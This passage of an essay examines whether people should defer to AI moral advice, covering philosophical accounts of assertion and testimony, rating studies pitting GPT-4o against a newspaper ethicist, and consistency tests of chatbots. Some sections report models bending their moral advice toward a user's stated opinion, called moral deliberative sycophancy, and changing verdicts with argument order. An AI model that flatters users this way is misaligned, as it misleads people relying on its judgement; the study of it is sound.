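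2. Only a moral agent can bear that responsibility.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So a machine cannot assert anything, and its output is not testimony.
5. So the output by itself gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything. It can justify a belief only if a person accepts responsibility for it.

They take their account of assertion from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that the meaning of a claim depends on what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who says that a pipe is made wholly of copper is committed to saying that it conducts electricity and to denying that it is made of aluminium. Some commitments are practical. A two-year-old who says that the house is on fire, but doesn't know that this is a reason to run, doesn't really mean what she says. Other people keep track of a speaker's commitments and hold her to them.

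Brandom contrasts human speakers with a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. But the parrot has not committed itself to any claim, such as that the object is coloured, and Brandom thinks it is at most a measuring instrument. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks.

The idea that asserting something involves responsibility fits ordinary conversation well. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, describes a chatbot that gives the wrong starting time for a film, apologises when the user complains, and later promises to be more careful. A human speaker would owe that particular listener the truth. The chatbot does not seem capable of owing anything, yet Löhr thinks people cannot make sense of the exchange without treating it as if it owed the user the truth.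 He would rather broaden the notion of responsibility than conclude that chatbots don't speak.

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, points out that people already challenge chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed by their evasions, none of which they do with thermometers. But people also get angry at printers, which give no testimony, so this behavior is evidence about users and doesn't show that chatbots can testify.

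Other philosophers have different views of what counts as assertion. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) say that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think some language models may meet the first requirement but not the second. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) place chatbots in an intermediate category, which they call "proto-assertors". Whichever term is best, Ann and Greg would have nobody to hold accountable for the answer they got.

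The claim that machines are not moral agents is easier to defend for existing systems than for all possible ones. Sparrow and Flenady's reason for it is that responsibility makes sense only where remorse and punishment do, and that these require an expressive body. But they say their argument works for anyone who denies that machines are moral agents, whatever the reason. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that AI systems could in principle be moral agents, even without consciousness, but that existing ones are not, because they lack mental states and moral understanding. If Semler is right, later systems might become moral agents.

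Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's ideas to conclude instead that an AI system can count as a rational agent if it can give and ask for reasons. The comparison with the parrot is weak here. The parrot can only squawk, whereas Ann could ask a chatbot whether her neighbours were wrong to have three children, and then point out that its reply conflicts with what it told her earlier. Sparrow and Flenady anticipate this objection. They grant that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured, but say that it cannot stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to stop. An AI that controls a car can stop at a red light, so their argument has to rest on responsibility. Even an AI that follows every implication of its advice has no way to answer for advice that ruins someone's life.

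Someone who is certain that chatbots make assertions could reverse this kind of argument. In a keynote talk, Schlangen (2025) gives the example that if assertion requires personhood and chatbots assert, then chatbots are persons. Most people would probably sooner deny that chatbots assert than accept that conclusion.

The last step is the weakest. A parrot that reliably squawks at red things gives listeners a reason to believe that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, and they allow that it may be enough that a person of sound judgement has seen a machine be reliable over time. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) also denies that AI systems can assert in the full sense, but holds that they may transmit knowledge in a different way. So the argument supports a narrower conclusion, which is that Ann can refer objections to a friend's advice back to the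 friend, but has to defend her own decision to rely on the app.

### Treating the app as an instrument

Petruzella borrows a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker between an informant and a mere source of information. A thermometer is a mere source, which people check for calibration rather than honesty.

Ann and Greg could treat the app in the same way. If they knew that it had been right about 90 per cent of similar questions, its answer would be good evidence about theirs, even if nobody had testified. Enoch's argument for deferring and the pessimists' objections would apply equally. The testimony gap therefore doesn't show that deferring to a machine is wrong.

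It is hard to find out how accurate the app is. Anyone can check a thermometer in iced water, but no later measurement will tell Ann and Greg whether they should have had a child. They could test the app on moral questions they have already settled, but a high score would show mainly that it agrees with them. Comparing its advice with that of human experts would help only if the experts were right.

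A chatbot is also an unusual instrument because it produces sentences on almost any subject. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds problems both with treating beliefs that people get from chatbots as instrument-based and with treating them all as testimony-based. Freiman (2024) proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that states a proposition, reaches the user with no other human directly involved, and seems to the user like something a person would say. This category describes Ann's experience well, but an answer can feel like a friend's advice even when no friend gave it.

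Perhaps the people behind it are the ethicists whose articles went into the database. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) rejects a similar idea, arguing that a language model inherits products of human testimony but not the standing of a testifier. It predicts that training preserves general patterns in what people write more consistently than it preserves who wrote something or what evidence undermined it. Ann might therefore be unable to tell whose view the app was repeating, or whether that person had since abandoned it. The ethicists also weren't writing about her and Greg.

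That leaves the company that made the app as a possible source of the testimony. Sparrow and Flenady think that when people seem to rely on a machine, someone has nearly always vouched for it, as a manufacturer does for its thermometers. Butlin and Viebahn add that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions. If an environmental charity had written the answer "have no child" into the app, it would be telling the couple that through the app. But a company that trains a language model does not know what answer Ann and Greg will get. It can vouch that the advice is usually good, which is different from vouching for this particular answer.

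Löhr denies that treating owners as the real speakers closes the gap. Sparrow and Flenady worry that it may be unfair to hold people responsible for claims they could not have checked. A law could make the company pay for harm its app causes, which would give it a reason to test the app carefully. But such a law would not mean that anyone at the company had told Ann and Greg not to have a child.

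### A good argument from any source

Suppose Ann asks the app why. It answers that a child born in Britain will probably cause greenhouse gas emissions for 80 years, that other people will suffer the effects, and that adopting would let the couple be parents without adding to the population. Ann can assess this argument without knowing anything about the app. She may notice that the argument supports adopting, although the app told the couple to have no child at all.

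Sparrow agrees that anyone can give what he calls theoretical advice, and that its value does not depend on its source, though he thinks it often fails to move people. Gogoshin uses Sparrow's tea towel example to make a similar point. Someone might read a moral message on a tea towel, know nothing about who printed it, think it over and decide to live by it without taking anyone's word for it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. They would therefore deny that the app has given Ann an argument. Even if they are right, Ann can read the app's sentences as English and consider the argument a person would express by writing them. Similarly, a mathematician could check a valid proof that the wind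 happened to trace in the sand, and she would be the one claiming that it was valid.

The source still matters, however. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that readers may have reason to respond differently to two identical texts if different thinking produced them. One reason is what a text leaves out. If a conscientious friend gives Ann three considerations, she has some reason to think there isn't a fourth that would change her mind. She can assume the same about the app only if it has a good record of not omitting such things. She also has to trust the figure of 80 years unless she looks it up.

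### Are language models indifferent to truth?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that language models produce bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as explaining that bullshit need not be false, and that the bullshitter mainly misrepresents what he is up to. Humphries, in a recording for the University of Arkansas, distinguishes soft bullshit, which is anything produced without regard for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves trying to deceive people about the nature of the enterprise. Hicks and colleagues think language models clearly produce at least one kind.

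"Indifferent to truth" can mean that a system does not care whether its output is true, or that whether a claim is true makes no difference to whether the system produces it. In people these usually go together, because someone who doesn't care about being right won't bother to check. But a machine can be indifferent in the first sense only, as a thermometer is when it gives accurate readings without caring about anything. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* raises a related objection, that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit does not fit a system that isn't an agent.

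If the app merely doesn't care about truth, Ann cannot trust its sincerity as she would trust a friend's, but she could still defer to it as an instrument if it had a good enough record. If the truth made no difference to its answers, though, she would have no reason to defer to it, because its answer would be no better than one from the letter tiles.

Reasoned persuasion would be less affected, since Ann could still check whether the app's conclusion followed from its premises. But she could not rely on the app to get the facts right or to mention the strongest objections. A system that produces plausible text whether or not it is true may also be good at producing persuasive but unsound arguments. How well hearing reasons protects Ann therefore depends on how carefully she examines them, and whether people do that with an AI's reasons is an empirical question.

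The charge fits some models better than others. *MUST READ* (2024), a blog post about the paper, quotes its claim that the programs are designed to produce text that looks truth-apt "without any actual concern for truth". A model that has only learned to continue text nearly fits this description. Butlin and Viebahn think that if developers also fine-tune a model for correctness, its outputs may have the function of describing the world. Developers now do a great deal of this training, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The truth therefore affects what current models produce in those subjects, even if the models don't care about it.

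No computer can check the answers to moral questions. Developers can train a model on people's judgements or written principles, and the model learns to give answers that those people would accept. Møller mentions Delphi, a research prototype that was trained on 1.7 million examples of human moral judgements and labels everyday actions as wrong, understandable or fine. Its answers depend on what people think, so they match the moral truth only as well as those people's judgements do. Sparrow cites the history of slavery as a reminder that the majority can be wrong.

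### What this means for a principal

Suppose the letting-agency manager's AI can give her moral arguments but not moral testimony. If it tells her that billing tenants for worn carpets would be wrong, without saying why, she should treat the objection like a warning light and give it weight according to how often such warnings have been right. A clerk who raised the same objection would be risking his reputation for good judgement, and perhaps his job. His willingness to do that would be some evidence that he had thought about it. The AI's objection doesn't provide this evidence, because the AI risks nothing by making it.

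If the AI explains that tenants shouldn't pay for the normal ageing of a building, the manager can judge the point for herself. If she accepts it and the landlord asks why she dropped the charge, she can give him the reason and defend it as her own. If the AI gives her only a verdict, she can tell him that it objected and why she trusts it, but she is still responsible for relying on it.

She is also accountable for charges the AI lets through. A tenant who receives an unfair bill can reasonably complain to her, and the fact that the system didn't flag the charge would not excuse her.

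None of this entitles her to ignore the AI just because it is a machine. Petruzella, writing about AI systems' reports of their own inner states, criticises people who dismiss a whole class of outputs without evaluating them. If the manager dismissed a sound point about carpets because nobody had vouched for it, the tenants would still be paying for wear they didn't cause.

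## GPT-4o and a newspaper ethicist: what would make an AI a moral expert?

The letting-agency manager should weigh her AI's objections by how often such objections have been right, but she does not know how often that is. She needs to know whether the AI is a moral expert, meaning it is markedly more likely than she is to judge moral questions correctly. Researchers have looked for evidence by comparing language models with human advisers. The best known of these is Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist.

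### How people rate AI advice

Danica Dillion and colleagues published two studies in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025). The Decoder describes both in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first, 501 US adults rated explanations of moral judgements written by other people or by GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. In the second, 900 people rated Appiah's and GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the advice from GPT-4o, a later model, as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead.

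Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, compared GPT-4 with weaker opponents, students in an introductory philosophy course. They asked the students to explain why certain acts were or were not wrong, picked the best answer for each of ten acts, and paired it with GPT-4's. The 286 US adults in the final sample, who did not yet know that a computer had written any of the answers, rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. Once told, participants identified the computer's answers more often than they would have by chance. GPT-4 therefore failed the part of the test that required its answers to pass for human ones, possibly because they seemed too good.

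One of the ten acts was robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student and GPT-4 both said this was wrong. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. A reader might reasonably prefer GPT-4's explanation, but that doesn't show which of the two would be right more often when the verdict is in doubt. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes GPT-4's advantage to style.

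In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to make the styles more alike by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. They point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns that Dillion's team used.

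Their pilot study involved 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). Others saw both pieces of advice without knowing who had written them, and chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The ethics experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, too few to rule out chance.

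The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas, and in 27.4 per cent of cases said they would rather have advice from an AI than from a human expert. A second group read advice from both, with the sources labelled, and judged the AI's more useful 46.8 per cent of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and judged the AI's more useful 53.7 per cent of the time. The rise from 27 to 47 per cent may not mean that reading the advice won people over, because the question also changed from whose advice they wanted to which advice was more useful. The seven-point gap between the second and third groups is easier to interpret. Both groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the gap shows that people thought slightly less of the AI's advice when they knew an AI had written it.

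GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, so these ratings apply to models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may well write advice that people like even more, but that wouldn't show how often the advice is right.

### Why a high rating is not a record of being right

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that crowd ratings are a poor test of ethical advice. Someone who reads a dilemma quickly may struggle to accept an answer that Appiah reached after long and earnest thought. Marcus saw no reason to assume that such readers' average judgement is more reliable than Appiah's.

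Raters can give the worse adviser the better score. Suppose most raters hold the correct view on 80 of 100 moral questions. An adviser who always states the majority view is right 80 times, and most raters agree with her every time. A second adviser is always right, but most raters agree with her only 80 times. If raters give higher marks to advice they agree with, the adviser who makes 20 mistakes will score higher.

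Peter, who often could not see why his housemates thought a man was sexist, would have made this mistake as a rater, giving the women low marks when they saw something he had missed. A moral expert is most useful to people on questions they would otherwise get wrong, but people's ratings of the expert are least informative on those questions.

Appiah's explanation of the Wharton results fits this worry. Terwiesch said in Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* that Appiah attributes them to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average" through its broad training. Giving the average view is sensible when most people are right, but it also repeats their mistakes. Terwiesch finds it hard to separate the quality of a model's advice from its delivery. He told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can persuade people that its ethical advice is good.

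None of this shows that GPT-4o gave worse advice than Appiah. Good advice often seems good to readers, and the preference for GPT-4 was not limited to people who had never studied ethics. But the ratings are weak evidence of reliability, especially in the cases where the manager would most need it.

### The credentials problem

Ann, who asked an app whether to have a child, could check its answers only if she already knew the right ones, in which case she wouldn't need the app. Philosophers call this the credentials problem. It shows only that people who need a moral expert may be unable to identify one, not that there are no moral experts.

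Howell replies that people can check an adviser's record on questions they can judge for themselves, and then trust the adviser on other questions. Howell adds that they can rely on what other people say about the adviser, much as they do when choosing a doctor.

Enoch relied on the first kind of evidence when he trusted Alon, whose earlier criticisms he had come to share. But a record on easy questions is useful only if the adviser does about as well on hard ones. This is often a fair assumption about people, since someone who notices unfairness in simple cases has probably had practice at noticing it. It is riskier for language models, which may do well on familiar kinds of case because their training data contained many of them, and then do worse on untidy ones.

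In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found a drop of this kind. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12 moral scenarios from published research. Each model had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, connect them with reasons, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. About 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from models. On all five tasks, every model did at least as well as members of the public who had answered the same questions. People would prefer GPT-4o's choice of relevant features to a layperson's about 58 per cent of the time.

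The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios in which the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant details, with less moral language to point them out. Three of the models did worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered. People would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choice of features to a layperson's only about 41 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which had done best on the published scenarios, no longer had a significant lead. In both experiments, the researchers compared the models with the best of several human responses to each scenario, so this demanding standard cannot explain why the models lost ground.

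Someone who had tested these models on tidy examples would therefore have overestimated how well they would do on her own problems. The manager could do better by carefully settling some real cases herself, then testing her AI on them with the whole correspondence included, but she would still learn nothing about its reliability on questions she cannot settle.

Howell's second reply raises the same problem about the people who vouch for the adviser. The expert panel in the Wharton pilot vouched for the advice to some extent, rating its usefulness just under five out of seven on average. But experts disagree, so it matters which of them the manager listens to. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements about cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. It was designed to predict what its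 trainer would advise in new cases, and it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. If that ethicist recommended the program, her recommendation would mainly show that its advice matched hers.

*Discerning What Matters* also compared laypeople with professional moral philosophers on the new scenarios. The judges, who were members of the public, did not rate the philosophers' answers higher on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may have no advantage in everyday moral problems, or they may have one that untrained judges cannot recognise. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it used only untrained judges.

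The two replies work better together. The manager has some reason to trust an AI if several people with different moral outlooks have each checked it on cases they know well, and all report that its answers include points they had missed and later accepted. People come to regard a friend as wise in roughly the same way, but that takes years, and developers usually replace a model sooner.

### Tests that need no answer key

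A tester can sometimes detect an adviser's mistake without knowing the right answer. Suppose a hotel guest asks an AI whether to expose the hotel's unethical practices. If the AI advises her to expose them, but advises against it when she gives the same facts in a different order, it has made a mistake regardless of which answer is better.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar recommend more tests of this sort in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026). They surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the views of online workers. Only 28 tested whether models were consistent, and three tested whether models could tell when they needed more information. Almost all the papers used scenarios whose writers had already picked out the relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues liken to doing 99 per cent of the work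 for the model.

They doubt that most complex moral questions have an answer researchers could use as a standard, because reasonable people disagree about them. They propose instead to ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model would reach verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only the kinds of mistake a reasonable person might make. None of the papers they surveyed had tested whether the reasons a model gives actually produce its verdicts.

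These are good standards for a system that people have to live and work with, but they describe a sensible colleague more than an expert. Two reasonable people can give opposite advice about whether to have a child, and Ann would have no reason to defer to either. Enoch's argument from risk requires an adviser who is more likely than she is to be right, which is a stronger condition than being reasonable.

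Consistency is the easiest of the four standards to measure. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday human life and half about decisions an AI agent might face. In each conversation, a simulated user described a dilemma, gave one consideration for acting and one against, and asked what to do. The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

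| Change to the conversation | What a robust model would do | What the four models did |
|---|---|---|
| The user brings up the weather | Keep its advice | Kept it |
| The user adds a relevant new fact | Adjust its advice | Mostly adjusted it, Claude least |
| The user says what she thinks she should do | Keep its advice | GPT and both Gemini models moved slightly towards her view; Claude did not move significantly |
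| The two considerations come in the opposite order | Keep its advice | Changed sides in 13–22 per cent of cases, depending on the model |
| The considerations come in two messages instead of one | Keep its advice | Changed sides in 10–24 per cent of cases |

No model met all the criteria. The failures over order matter most for expertise, because they limit how reliable a model can be. Suppose that each dilemma has one right answer. A model that recommends an act in one order and advises against it in the other is then wrong at least once. If it does this in 22 per cent of cases, it is wrong at least 11 per cent of the time across the two orders, even if all its other answers are right. Its accuracy on these dilemmas is therefore at most 89 per cent, below the 90 per cent of the adviser in the earlier example.

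This limit depends on each dilemma having a single right answer, but the researchers deliberately chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. If both options are acceptable, the model's advice was not wrong, though something irrelevant still determined which advice it gave. Its answers to simpler questions, such as whether to bill tenants for worn carpets, may be more consistent.

The models tended to favour whichever consideration came last. This effect was significant only when the considerations were in separate messages, so a user can partly guard against it by putting everything she knows into one message. She could also ask again in a new conversation, with the points in a different order, and treat a different answer as a warning.

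On average, the user's own view shifted the advice only slightly, by between 2 and 6.5 per cent of the researchers' scoring scale, but in individual cases the shift reached 75 per cent. The models' arguments changed as well as their conclusions. After a user had stated a view, responses more often contained language that justified it, such as reassurance that she could go ahead with a clear conscience. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. If the manager says that she thinks a charge is fair and the AI agrees, its agreement is weaker evidence that the charge is fair than the same answer would have been before she gave her opinion.

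Tests on distraction have given more encouraging results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then repeated the request with irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated chat history added. They did not use another language model to mark the lists, because they would first have had to know that it could recognise what matters morally. They compare using a model as the marker to having students "mark each other's homework".

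Instead, they used software that turns text into numbers representing its meaning, and compared each model's lists with and without the distractions. A similarity score of 1 would mean the lists had the same meaning. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not the main content.

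This doesn't show that the newer models have overcome the weakness Kilov's team found in 2025. The earlier experiment compared models with people, while this one compared each model with itself. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model that listed "honesty, fairness and avoiding harm" for every case would get a perfect score. The measure may also be too coarse to detect an important omission. If a list of ten considerations about a deposit dispute left out the fact that the carpets were already worn when the tenants moved in, it would probably look much the same, even though that fact might decide the case.

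Still, these results agree with the finding about the weather. Models from early 2026 seem fairly good at ignoring irrelevant material, but less good at ignoring the order of the arguments or the opinion of the person asking. Models released since then may behave differently. Tests like these can rule out an unreliable adviser, but a model that is consistently wrong could pass them all.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

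Even if the manager found an AI with a good record, she would still have to decide what to do with her own opinion when the AI disagreed. *Epistemic Deference to AI*, by the philosopher Benjamin Lange, compares two answers, using examples from medicine and finance rather than ethics. According to preemptionism, a reliable AI's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. Lange prefers the total evidence view, according to which the user should weigh the verdict together with her own reasons.

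The case for replacement is that the AI is right more often than she is, so any compromise between its view and hers will make her less accurate. This is hard to dispute when there are only two opinions to consider. In the earlier example, where she is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI's answer is more likely to be right when they disagree.

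The two views can lead to different conclusions when a third opinion is added. Suppose a colleague who is right 80 per cent of the time also thinks the AI is wrong, that his errors are independent too, and that both answers seemed equally likely at the start. If the manager discards her own judgement and weighs only the AI against the colleague, the AI has a 69 per cent chance of being right. If she also counts her own judgement, the least reliable of the three, the chance falls to 49 per cent, so ignoring her own judgement would make her far too confident in the AI.

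Lange raises three objections to replacement, and they do not all carry over to ethics equally well.

One problem is that an authority may not have considered everything the user knows. An AI's past success makes this worse, because users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. The manager, for example, may know that a tenant is ill or that the landlord promised new carpets. In these cases the AI lacks ordinary information, and she can supply it and ask again. The problem is harder to fix when the AI has all the facts but gives too little weight to one of them, such as a promise. She can't correct that by telling it more, and if she has set her own reasons aside, she has no way to notice the mistake.

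Another objection is that people can become trapped in trusting a bad authority. Lange thinks AI systems are especially dangerous here because they can shape what users see, and because they show no hesitation or self-doubt when they go wrong. The danger is greater in ethics in one respect, because a bad financial forecast eventually costs money, whereas someone with a mistaken moral view may never meet an event that contradicts it. Her own moral reactions and other people's complaints may be the only signs that something is wrong. If she lets the AI's verdict replace her reactions and asks the AI to assess the complaints, she has no independent check.

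The third objection is that a user who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output is left with none. This may be acceptable in medicine, where a patient mainly wants the right diagnosis. In ethics, the objection is close to Hills's complaint about Eleanor, who knew that eating meat was wrong but not why. It has less force against a chatbot that explains itself, if the user weighs the explanation. Adding a bare verdict to one's own reasons doesn't meet Hills's complaint either, since Eleanor could treat her friend's word as one consideration among several and understand the issue no better. The total evidence view protects people from some errors but doesn't give them moral understanding.

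Lange does not want users to second-guess a good system all the time. He thinks they should normally defer to an AI that has shown itself more reliable than they are, unless one of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider.

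On most moral questions, at least one of these exceptions applies to a general chatbot. Nobody has shown that any chatbot is reliable across all of ethics, and tests have found repeated errors of the kinds in the table. On controversial questions, some thoughtful people will disagree with any answer it gives. So although Lange's rule recommends deferring to a well-tested cancer detector, it gives no general permission to defer to a chatbot about right and wrong. The chatbot's answer can still count as one reason among others.

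A narrower system might earn more trust. If an independent adjudicator rules on deposit disputes, the manager could compare a few hundred of her AI's objections with the rulings in those cases. She would then have a record of how it does on the kind of question she most often faces, without having to mark the answers herself. But the adjudicator applies the rules on deposits, so the record would be only as good a guide to fairness as those rules are.

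## The laptop promised to an uncle: do people weigh an AI's reasons or defer?

Under Lange's rule, the letting-agency manager should weigh her AI's verdict together with her own reasons. Psychologists have begun to test whether people actually do this when a machine gives them moral advice. In one dilemma they use, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. Should they keep the promise or take the extra money?

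In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) describe three experiments on everyday conflicts of this kind. They wanted to know whether an AI's advice changes people's moral judgements and, if so, whether people are persuaded by its reasons or take its word.

### A chatbot and a philosopher give the same advice

In the first experiment, 189 adults in the UK read six dilemmas, including the laptop and one about skipping a birthday party to see a favourite band. After each dilemma they read four sentences of advice, then moved a slider between the selfish option (−50) and the generous one (50). Some participants always got selfish advice and others always generous. For the laptop, participants given selfish advice read about what the extra $100 could pay for and were told that the uncle would understand. Those given generous advice were told that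 keeping the promise would strengthen his trust.

GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told only some participants so and told the others that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. The label did not significantly change how much the advice influenced people's answers. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous.

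Everyone in this experiment received advice and answered each dilemma only once. The 13-point gap therefore shows that the advice mattered, but not how far either kind of advice moved people from what they would have said on their own.

### An adviser that recommends potted plants

The second experiment measured judgements before and after the advice. The 490 participants thought they were helping to test a new system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. Each answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, along with some other questions. They then asked AdviceAI two questions of their own. The researchers had instructed it to give some participants useful answers and others useless ones. For example, when one participant in the second group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties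 of potted plant.

Participants rated the good adviser's quality at 38 on average and the poor adviser's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. They then read the original dilemma with one of the sensible pieces of advice from the first experiment, which they believed AdviceAI had just written.

The poor adviser was as persuasive as the good one. According to the researchers' statistical model, selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever adviser gave it. Generous advice moved them towards the generous option by about 6 points if the adviser had been good and about 11 if it had been poor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the effects of selfish and generous advice was therefore 24 points for the good adviser and 29 for the poor one. Given the margin of error, any advantage for the good adviser was at most about 5 points.

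Enoch trusted Alon because of Alon's record. These participants had also seen an adviser's record, but it made no detectable difference. That record was short, though. Its bad answers were also absurd rather than immoral, so some people may have attributed them to a fault that had gone away by the time the sensible advice appeared. After reading that advice, participants raised the poor adviser's average rating from −33 to about zero.

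The 18-point shift is probably larger than usual for everyday dilemmas. Landes and colleagues chose the laptop and car dilemmas because advice labelled as AI-written had shifted people's judgments about them in the first experiment. The advice had made no significant difference on three of the six original dilemmas.

### Good reasons, no reasons and fortune-telling squirrels

In the third experiment, AdviceAI gave all 663 participants useful answers to their own questions and then recommended the selfish option in the dilemma. The researchers varied only what came after the recommendation. The examples below are from the laptop dilemma.

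| What followed the recommendation | Average change in judgement |
|---|---|
| The reasons used in the earlier experiments, such as what the extra $100 could buy | About 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma | About 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price | About 7 points more generous |

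The last two figures are from the paper, and the first is calculated from its averages for the top two groups combined. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. People who read the real reasons agreed more strongly that AdviceAI had backed up its recommendation and that its reasons had made them rethink. But they did not move significantly further than people who read no reasons.

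Landes and colleagues argue by elimination. An adviser might persuade people because they trust it, because they find its reasons convincing, or just because it recommended something. The first two experiments count against trust as the explanation, and the third counts against the reasons. The researchers therefore conclude that participants deferred to the recommendation itself, as long as nothing in the advice was obviously wrong. They describe this as treating moral advice as "good enough", much as someone might glance over an email drafted by a chatbot before sending it.

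The patient in Sliwa's cyanide example does something similar, checking only that the doctor is sober and the remedy isn't absurd. Participants who went against the advice when its reasons were about squirrels had evidently read those reasons. But Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people the other way, and they treat that result with caution.

### Does equal persuasion show deference?

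The conclusion that the reasons had no effect depends on an imprecise null result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their extra effect, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −1 to 7 points. The reasons may therefore have added nothing or doubled the effect of the bare recommendation.

The "good" reasons were also weak. They were the selfish advice from the first experiment, which participants there rated 39 out of 100 for quality on average. Someone who carefully considered the claim that her uncle would see a broken promise as a smart financial move might well give it almost no weight. Her judgement would then change no more than if she had read no reasons, even though she had done what critics of deference want. Generous advice, which participants rated at 79, would make the comparison more informative, but the third experiment didn't include any.

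The version without reasons still included the main reason for breaking the promise, because it restated the dilemma, including the fact that the laptop could sell for $300 online. Participants had already read this, but reading it again next to a recommendation to sell may have made the money seem more important.

Even if the two groups had moved by the same amount, they might have moved for different reasons. One person might shift 7 points because AdviceAI said so, and another because she was persuaded that the money mattered, but the experiment would record the same result for both. The experiment does show that reasons are not necessary for persuasion, since people moved without them. People who were given reasons may still have considered them.

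It is also odd to call the result deference if the adviser's reliability played no part. Eleanor believed her friend because she knew the friend was trustworthy, but the advice influenced these participants just as much when it came from an adviser they had rated poorly. Some may have taken a selfish recommendation as permission to do what they already wanted, or guessed that the researchers expected the advice to have an effect. Landes and colleagues use a fairly weak definition of deference, on which a person defers if she gives someone's word considerable weight as evidence, even if she has other reasons too.

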